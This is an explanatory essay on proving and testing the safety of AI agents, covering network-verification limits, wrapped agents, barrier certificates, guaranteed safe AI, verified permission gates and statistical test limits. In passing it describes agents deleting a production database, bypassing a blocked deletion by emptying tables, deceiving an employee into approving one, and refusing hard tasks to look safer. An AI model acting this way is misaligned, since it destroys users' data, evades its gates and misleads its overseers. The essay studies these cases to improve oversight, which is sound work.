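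Proof remains hard even when the network is narrow. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks with at most four units per layer whose output becomes their next input, much as a neural controller acts repeatedly on a machine. Deciding whether such a network can reach a forbidden region within $T$ steps is NP-complete when the checker's running time is measured against $T$ itself. When it is measured against the number of digits in $T$, the problem is NEXP-complete, and no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. The undecidability proof stores a computer's whole memory in the digits of a few numbers, so the result depends on unlimited precision. A deployed controller has only finitely many states because real hardware rounds its numbers.

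Most large language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position of a text draws information from other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, analyse a simplified class in which each position attends to exactly one other. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. If "accepting" stands for issuing a forbidden command, the problem is to decide whether some prompt can trigger a violation.

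The problem is so hard because a small transformer can check whether its input is a correct record of an enormous count. For a transformer whose size is polynomial in $n$, the shortest accepted input may have more than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is already 4.3 billion for $n = 5$. Deployed models have a limited context window, and if a prompt that fits in the window triggers a violation, anyone can verify this by running the model on it. A fixed window therefore makes the question about as hard as the formula example, which is much easier than the unrestricted problem but still has no fast general method.

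### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Worst-case results do not show how hard a particular network is to verify, and verifiers succeed on many real networks. They usually start by computing limits on what each unit can output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of why this can fail. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Each $y$ lies between −2 and 2, so simply adding these limits gives a range of −4 to 4 for $y_1 + y_2$. But $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$, which never exceeds 2. The sum therefore always stays below 3, but the simple method cannot prove it. Better methods track how each unit depends on the original inputs.

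If the limits are still too loose, verifiers use *branch-and-bound*, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes for neural controllers. The verifier splits the problem into cases, by dividing the input region or by treating a unit's on and off states separately. It computes new limits for each case and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With $k$ units that could be on or off, there may be $2^k$ cases, so verifiers often run out of time and return no answer.

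*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, the largest of which uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Verification tools may not be able to prove every property of this classifier. NNV, one of the tools entered for this benchmark, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The number of inputs also matters. One benchmark includes networks with 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region finely.

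Transformers are much harder to verify. The competition's transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which the benchmark's designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The task is to prove within 100 seconds that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 cannot change the classification. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that practical verification of transformers is still largely out of reach.

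In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights (about 24 million parameters, at four bytes each). The initial bounds were tight enough that the verifier did not have to split the problem. Memory was the main obstacle in their experiments. When the verifier split the problem into thousands of cases for a handwritten-digit classifier with only 1.5 megabytes of weights, it needed about 1.5 gigabytes for its own variables.

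Newer methods give tighter limits, but the papers still test them on small image classifiers. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) both use networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The language models that control agents typically have billions of parameters.

A typical proof in this field also covers far fewer inputs than the deletion rule requires. It shows only that small changes to one photograph do not change its label. The deletion rule must hold for everything the agent might receive from users, files and tools, and nobody knows how to describe mathematically which of those inputs contain a genuine approval.

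### Checking a bounded policy

Since nobody can verify the language model directly, an operator can limit what it controls. One option is to replace it with a *finite-state controller*, a table that gives the next action and the next internal state for each combination of internal state and observation. The language model may help write the table, but it doesn't make decisions during the run. Another option is a wrapper that lets the model choose among a small fixed set of actions and blocks everything else.

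The checker also needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. It combines this model with the controller into a *product*, in which each state pairs a controller state with an environment state, and computes the probability of reaching a bad state. This method is called *probabilistic model checking*.

Suppose the wrapper allows the coding agent only to clear storage volumes tagged "temporary" and to declare its task finished. According to the environment model, one tag in 10,000 is wrong and the volume holds production data. If we merge states that behave alike, the product has three states: working, finished and violated. In each step, the working agent clears one volume, with the following possible results:

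| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Violated | 0.0001 |
| Finished | 0.0999 |
| Working | 0.9 |

Let $v$ be the probability that a working agent ever reaches the violated state. It either gets there in the next step or keeps working and faces the same probability again, so

$$v = 0.0001 + 0.9v, \qquad v = 0.001.$$

The risk over a whole run is therefore 0.001, ten times the risk of a single step. If the wrapper stops the agent after $H$ steps, the risk is $0.001\,(1 - 0.9^H)$, or about 0.00065 for $H = 10$.

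These figures depend on how soon the language model decides it has finished. An operator who doesn't want to rely on this can have the checker assume that the model makes the worst possible choices, which here means never finishing. The violation probability is then $1 - 0.9999^H$, or about 1% over 100 steps. This upper bound holds for any language model inside the wrapper, whatever its training or the tasks users give it, provided that the model cannot recognize the wrongly tagged volumes and choose them on purpose. If it could, the violation probability might be close to 1.

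The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts needed to describe the environment. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states. Treating a language model as the controller is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different sequences of ten tokens.

### Barrier certificates

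A *barrier certificate* can prove a limit on the risk without listing every state. In the probabilistic version, someone finds a function $B$ that gives each state a number of at least 0, with the following properties:

- $B$ is at least 1 in every bad state.
- $B$ is at most $\eta$ in the starting state.
- The expected value of $B$ after the next step is never higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching a bad state is then at most $\eta$. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts a fair or unfavourable game with \$0.01 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$1, because a higher chance would mean the game increases their money on average.

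In the three-state example, let $B$ be 0.01 for working, 0 for finished and 1 for violated. From the working state, the expected next value is $0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.0091$. This is below 0.01, so the violation probability is at most 1%. The true probability is 0.1%, and setting $B$ to 0.001 in the working state would prove an upper bound of exactly 0.1%.

This certificate fails if the agent never finishes, but a variant lets the expected value of $B$ rise by up to $c$ per step and limits the risk over $H$ steps to $\eta + cH$. With $B = 0$ in the working state and $c = 0.0001$, the risk over 100 steps is again at most 1%.

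Checking such a certificate requires knowing the probabilities of the environment's responses. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) estimate certificates from sampled trajectories when these probabilities are unknown. Their certificates are slightly different in that they mark out a region of states from which the agent's policy appears safe. They construct a strict region that tolerates few violations and a larger one that tolerates more, each with a chosen level of confidence. They then train the agent further on states between the two boundaries, which makes its behaviour there more reliable and the estimates tighter.

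The result is a claim about a rate, with a confidence level, and it assumes that trajectories sampled during training represent those in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial. It may be reasonable for the standard simulated control tasks they use, but it is one of the hardest assumptions to justify for a general-purpose agent.

### What the agent loses

The three-state agent is easy to analyse because it can do very little. It cannot write a script, install software or use a service that its designers did not anticipate. If the wrapper also let it run any shell command, the environment model would have to describe the effects of every possible command, and the product would no longer be small. Nayebi thinks developers are unlikely to restrict their agents in this way, and prefers statistical guarantees and monitoring.

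However, an operator does not need a verdict on every possible program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. A company with a dozen routine maintenance jobs could write such a list. Writing one for a general-purpose agent is much harder, because users expect the agent to handle jobs that nobody has thought of.

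A compromise is to restrict only the actions relevant to a particular constraint. The coding agent could run any command in a sandbox without credentials, while every request that affects stored data goes through a small wrapper. A proof about the wrapper would then cover the deletion rule, and the agent would keep its other abilities. But a rule against emailing customers would need another wrapper and another proof. Each wrapper must also cover every route to what it protects. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database through a call to the cloud provider, so a wrapper around the database software alone would not have stopped it.

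## What can be proved about an agent that acts in the real world?

A proof about an agent in the real world has to start from a mathematical description of that world, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the description. In the wrapper example, the crucial part of the description was the share of storage tags that are wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of reasoning for far more capable systems. It argues that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that tests alone cannot show that it meets them.

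### World model, specification and verifier

The *guaranteed safe AI* proposal combines three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces checkable evidence that the agent meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For the coding agent, the specification would be the deletion rule. The world model would have to cover the databases, the cloud provider and the employees who grant approvals. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove facts about inputs and outputs, for example that the agent never sends a certain command. Whether a command destroys production data depends on where the company stores that data. The definition therefore requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, if possible,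 to include too much rather than too little.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows part of each scale.

| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
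| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier searches for failures and can calculate how much of the system's state space it has not covered. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, and an absolute proof is the special case where this limit is zero. The proposal therefore includes claims about the rate of failure as well as claims that failure is impossible. The calculation for the wrapper that clears temporary volumes had a level 9 verifier and a level 3 specification, but its world model would reach level 3 only if experts had audited the figure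 for wrong tags.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the agent to meet the specification whichever behaviours occur. For example, an employee might approve a deletion, refuse it or ignore the request. If the set includes approving every request unread, a verifier may still be able to prove that no deletion happens without approval, but it can't prove that the company never loses valuable data.

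### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The programme's organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before.

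By November 2025 the programme had also cancelled a phase of specialised machine-learning research. Dalrymple, then its director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme redirected that phase's £18 million to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped a second funding round for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents.

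Some work outside software continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists an active Oxford project on certifying "AI agents in the world". The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so they are not evidence that modelling the physical world is impossible. With these changes, though, the programme's main demonstrations will come from software, where an accurate world model is easiest to build.

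### Physics, biology and human behaviour

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it can produce strong guarantees outside software any time soon. They argue that proofs need complete rules, which nobody has for physics, biology or human behaviour. Even with such rules, a prediction would need accurate data about the starting state.

A machine that makes DNA to order illustrates both problems. To prove that it will never make anything harmful, a verifier would have to predict what any sequence could do in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which they chose for its simplicity. By contrast, the human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

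Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. One of their near-term suggestions is a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If a list of forbidden sequences defines those pathogens, the proof needs no model of the human body, because it concerns only which orders the machine accepts. However, it provides no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

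Defenders of the approach reply that it does not require certainty, only a numerical bound on the probability of failure. The published definition accepts such bounds. An uncertain world model can still produce one if the calculation includes the uncertainty.

The critics respond that only a limit very close to zero would be useful against the worst threats, because an attacker may need just one success. They add that even a 50% guarantee would take almost as much modelling as a near-certain one. Their first point is right for pathogens, but a looser limit would be useful for many other constraints. For example, a company would benefit from a proven limit of one lost database per million runs.

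The claim about modelling effort is too strong. Proving the wrapper's 1% limit over 100 steps required only one fact about storage tags and almost nothing about the language model. A crude world model can give a valid limit if all its errors overstate the risk. But once an agent can run arbitrary commands, such a model must include the possibility that almost any command might destroy data, so the proven limit rises towards 100% and becomes useless.

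Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But its world model might be an unreadable neural network, which would rank at level 1 on their scale. An agent can also do serious damage without understanding its surroundings well. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this helps people find mistakes, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong.

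### How much does an error in the world model matter?

Suppose a verifier proves that the violation probability over $n$ steps is at most $q$ in the world model. Suppose also that at each step, whatever the agent has done so far, the real world departs from the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A violation then requires either a run in which the model itself allows one or a departure at some step, so the real violation probability $p$ satisfies

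$$p \le q + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \le q + n\varepsilon.$$

Dalrymple and colleagues give the case $q = 0$, where the agent complies with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps, the probability of a violation could still be as high as 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even with an absolute proof. To guarantee a probability of at most one in a million over 100 steps, the model must be wrong no more than about once in 100 million steps.

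The main weakness of the defenders' reply is that it does not explain how to find $\varepsilon$, which depends on what the agent does. A world model of a company like PocketOS might treat the backups as independent of the database. Its average error over past runs could be one in a million, even if it were wrong every time an agent made the one call that deletes both. The formula needs a limit on the error that holds for every action the agent might take, but records of past runs cover only the actions that earlier agents chose.

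Developers can make this worse by trying many agents until the verifier accepts one, since that agent's plan may work only because of a mistake in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimizes for that measure.

One remedy is to use many possible world models, weighted by plausibility. Bengio's bound on the risk of a single action uses the same idea. This works only if some of the models are close to the truth. If none of them allows for the loss of the backups, the calculation will be overconfident however many models it includes. In his thesis, Ammann also calls for tools that check, while a system runs, whether new observations fit the world model. But if a single call can delete the backups, these tools may detect a mismatch only after the backups are gone.

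### Proofs about the software around the agent

World-model error is much smaller for software, because engineers have documented what each processor instruction is supposed to do. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes how programmers use *proof assistants* to write a formal specification and prove that code always satisfies it, including in cases nobody thought to test. A small program checks every step of the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, so an AI can write the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

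The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labour it required. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code. That is 435 lines of code per person-year. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

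Such proofs take much less work with AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on large numbers of generated inputs.

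The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no computer could try them all.

Proofs about code usually avoid this with an *invariant*, a statement that stays true at every step. For example, a loop might read a file from memory one byte at a time. If the reading position starts inside the file, and each pass either keeps it inside or ends the loop, the program never reads outside the file, whatever the file's length or content.

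The comparison with seL4 is imperfect because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, whereas a library proved never to crash can still return wrong answers. The new proofs also assume particular models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Still, one project covered 123 libraries, while the older methods took 20 person-years for a single small kernel.

Other projects are extending these methods. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on the widely used x86 architecture. The proof is about the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

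Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into a formal language. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that it does not establish that the toolkit is correct. A proof covers only the formal model and the specification, and either may fail to match the real code or what its users need. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the formal model and the specification, which people still have to check.

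### A verified permission system for the coding agent

A company could use these methods to build a gate between the coding agent and its databases. The gate would follow simple rules:

- When a person approves a deletion, the gate adds that database to a list.
- When the agent requests a deletion, the gate carries it out only if the database is on the list, and then removes the entry.
- The gate refuses all other deletion requests.

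The invariant is that every deletion so far has used up a separate, earlier approval. It holds at the start, when there have been no deletions, and each rule preserves it, so it holds after any sequence of requests. Like the worst-case limit for the wrapper, this proof holds for any language model, even one optimized to destroy the data.

The gate rules out one route to an unapproved deletion, provided that only people can add approvals and database names always refer to the right storage. Like any wrapper, it does not cover other routes, such as deleting the database with a cloud password that the agent finds in a configuration file.

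The proof also does not cover harmful actions that the permissions allow. A coding agent needs to change records to do its job, so it could overwrite every customer's details with blanks without making a deletion request. It could also get a careless employee to approve deleting a production database by describing it as an old test copy. A stricter gate could require a fresh backup before each large change, and someone could prove that it enforces this rule. But a rule that allows only the changes the user wanted would be very hard to write.

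Suppose that, without a gate, the agent destroys production data in 10 of every 100,000 runs, 7 through unapproved deletion requests and 3 by overwriting records. If the agent otherwise behaves as before, a verified gate reduces the total to 3. But an agent whose request is refused may look for another way to finish its task, such as emptying the tables one by one. If it does so in 2 of the 7 blocked runs, the total is 5. The proof doesn't establish which total is right, so the company would have to run the agent behind the gate and count the runs in which it destroys data.

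## How much do test runs without a violation show?

If a company runs its coding agent 3,000 times and sees no unapproved deletion, it can be fairly confident that the violation probability is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the probability is below 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million runs without a violation. These figures assume that the runs are independent and come from the deployment distribution, that the agent stays the same throughout, and that the judge labels every run correctly.

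### The 3/n rule

The 95% upper limit is the violation probability $p$ at which $n$ independent runs would all be clean only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 runs without a violation, the exact 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 0.000998. The 95% is the chance that an agent with that rate would violate at least once during the test. If a company tested 20 agents that each violate once in 1,000 runs on average, about one of them would finish 3,000 runs without a violation. The chance that a particular agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

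*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts, so a clean result supports an upper limit of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful output. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 prompts would get it 95% of the time.

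Kaur also calculates that 520 prompts without a violation should lower an evaluator's odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The same result should lower the odds that the rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000 by less than 3%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are good evidence about common failures, a point many critics of benchmarks overlook, but almost no evidence about rare ones.

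### When some runs contain a violation

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the rule to tests with violations. If $k$ of $n$ runs violate the constraint, the lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ of the 95% interval solve

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

If the true violation rate were at the interval's lower limit, the chance of seeing $k$ or more violations would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer would be 2.5%. With one violation in 3,000 runs, the interval is about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 540. If $k = 0$, the lower limit is zero, and an evaluator who wants only an upper limit can allow a 5% chance there instead of 2.5%, which gives the 3/n rule again. With this one-sided limit, one violation raises the number of runs needed to support a rate below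 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,740.

The interval is only meaningful if the evaluator states what counts as a run. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, a rate with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

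Runs that produce no usable answer raise a similar problem. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) leaves them out of the denominator and reports their number separately. It notes that leaving them out favours a model that refuses to start hard tasks. The four best models violated a constraint in 22 to 24% of their runs with usable answers. At rates that high, a few hundred runs are informative, but the benchmark's three runs per task were too few to rank the four models.

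*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to decide whether a customer should accept an agent whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. An agent passes if the upper limit on its failure probability is at most 5% with 90% confidence. An episode counts as a failure if the agent exceeds its safety budget or does not complete the task, so an agent cannot pass by stopping early. The researchers tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained four agents, each with a different algorithm, and ran 10,000 episodes per test condition.

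Without added noise, only two of the twelve agents passed. A third agent failed in 4.60% of its episodes, below the threshold, but did not pass because its upper limit was 5.10%. The failure rate of one of the two passing agents rose from 2.9% to 38.9% when the testers added modest random noise to its sensor readings. A certificate therefore covers only the conditions the testers used, and the protocol gives a separate verdict for each noise level.

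At these settings, an agent passes with no failures in 45 episodes or one failure in 77. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting small and extending the test only while a pass still looks possible. However, the Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes that the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance. An agent that fails in exactly 5% of episodes has a 9.9% chance of passing after 45. If the tester extends the test to 77 episodes after one failure in the first 45, the agent's total chance of passing rises to 14.5%, above the 10% that the confidence level allows. A tester who wants to be able to stop at several points needs a stricter limit at each one.

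### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models, when they began to rely on software to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, a system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

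Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate $\lambda$ as having a probability distribution. An observer with no prior information who sees no failure for a time $t_0$ assigns $\lambda$ the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability of surviving a further time $t$ is then

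$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. So a company that knows only that its agent has completed 3,000 runs without a violation should expect about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean, and can be 95% confident about only the next 158.

Testing is still feasible for some demanding targets. Suppose a run of the coding agent takes ten minutes and the company can run 10,000 copies in parallel. Three million runs would then take about two days, so the company could test a target of one in a million if it could pay for the computation. Testing a target of one in a billion would take 5.7 years, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that they had not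 set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

### How much can prior belief reduce the testing?

Evidence from outside the test, such as a proof about part of the system, can reduce the number of runs needed. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the evaluator to state a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible violation rates, and few people can justify one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the evaluator states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

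Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. Suppose an evaluator believes with probability $\theta$ that the developers have achieved an ambitious goal $g$, so that $p \le g$, and wants to show that $p$ is below a less strict target $b$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly on $g$ and the rest just above $b$. The reason is that a car far worse than $b$ would soon have an accident, while one only slightly worse could easily produce a long clean record. After $n$ clean miles, the probability that the car meets the target is therefore at least

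$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $b$ to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $g$ to a hundredth of that. The classical calculation, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An evaluator who starts out 90% confident in the goal ($\theta = 0.9$) needs 69 million, and one who starts out 10% confident ($\theta = 0.1$) needs 476 million. If the coding agent's target is one in a million and the goal is one in 100 million, the same two evaluators need about 755,000 and 5.2 million clean runs, compared with 3 million under the 3/n rule. No number of clean runs can support a rate below $g$, because the evaluator has stated no belief about rates that low.

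The 90% needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify could provide it. For the coding agent, this might be the permission gate from the previous section. A good track record with earlier agents is harder to use. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article shows that if a development method has succeeded $m$ times out of $m$, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(m+1)/(m+2)$. Ten successes would give 92%. But counting ten successes requires knowing that each of the ten earlier agents had a violation rate below one in 100 million, and showing this by testing takes 300 million clean runs per agent.

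Even a prior that seems neutral, such as one that treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, contains assumptions that can greatly change how many successful runs are needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found that with this prior, 4,602 successes in a row support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will also succeed. When they kept only the probabilities that the prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst within each range, the same claim required between 39,000 and 47,000 successes in a row. They also found that if the beliefs stated before testing are too weak, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

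### What can make the limit wrong?

The limit from the 3/n rule applies only to the situations in the test. If none of the 3,000 test tasks includes a credential failure like the one at PocketOS, the limit doesn't show how the agent handles one. Kaur points out that harm could be concentrated in situations that almost never occur in the test but are common in use. A later section covers this problem.

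Test runs are often less independent than they look, because evaluators write many tasks from the same few templates. If each template has $m$ variants and outcomes within a template have correlation $\rho$, a standard correction divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 runs count as about 880 independent runs, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case even very slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

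The agent must also stay the same. If the company fixes a fault that the test revealed, or the vendor updates the model, the earlier runs tested a different version. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence still counts for the new one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the evaluator is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the evaluator is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the evaluator's strong prior belief applied only to the old version.

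### Judge errors

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made large simulated tests affordable, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test software and the judge. If a judge catches a share $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of compliant runs, the rate of flagged runs is

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

The table shows how many of a million runs a judge would flag if it missed 20% of violations, wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 compliant runs, or did both.

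| True violation rate | True violations | Flagged, if the judge misses 20% | Flagged, if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | Flagged, with both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,990 | 8,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,100 | 1,080 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | about 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

At this rate of false flags, even an agent that never violates its constraint would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a flag.

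Someone who knows $s$ and $f$ could solve the equation for $p$, but small mistakes in $f$ have large effects on the result. In the middle row, with both errors, the judge flags 1,080 of a million runs. An evaluator who thinks $f$ is 0.0009 instead of 0.001 will estimate the violation rate at 2.3 in 10,000, more than twice the true value, and one who thinks $f$ is 0.0011 will get a negative rate. It is usually better to have people check the flagged runs, since there are only 1,080 of them.

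Missed violations have a smaller effect on the calculation. If the judge misses a random 20%, the limit after $n$ clean runs becomes $3/(0.8n)$, so the company needs 3,750 runs instead of 3,000. The company could check the 20% figure by planting violations in the records of test runs. If the judge catches all 14 of 14 planted violations, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 20%. But this works only if the planted violations resemble the real ones. A judge that looks for deletion commands will miss every run in which the agent overwrites records instead of deleting them, and additional clean runs can't correct for that.

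The choice of judge also determines which rate the test measures. Kaur notes that a stricter judge also flags borderline cases, so the counted event is more common and its rate is easier to measure. For example, the company could count every destructive command the agent sends without first checking for approval, even if the command fails. The company would then need far fewer runs to get a usable estimate, but it would still have to work out how often such a command leads to lost data.

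### Proven lower bounds for language models

Sampling is even less informative for showing that a model is *not* safe enough. Until a violation appears, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the probability of a violation is zero, and a violation with probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ samples to appear on average. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a way to prove a positive lower limit without waiting for a violation.

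Their method treats the possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token, a word or part of a word. The model supplies the probability of every branch, and the method searches the tree for harmful responses:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, and compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets.
2. Extend the partial response that best combines high probability with activations that point in the harmful direction.
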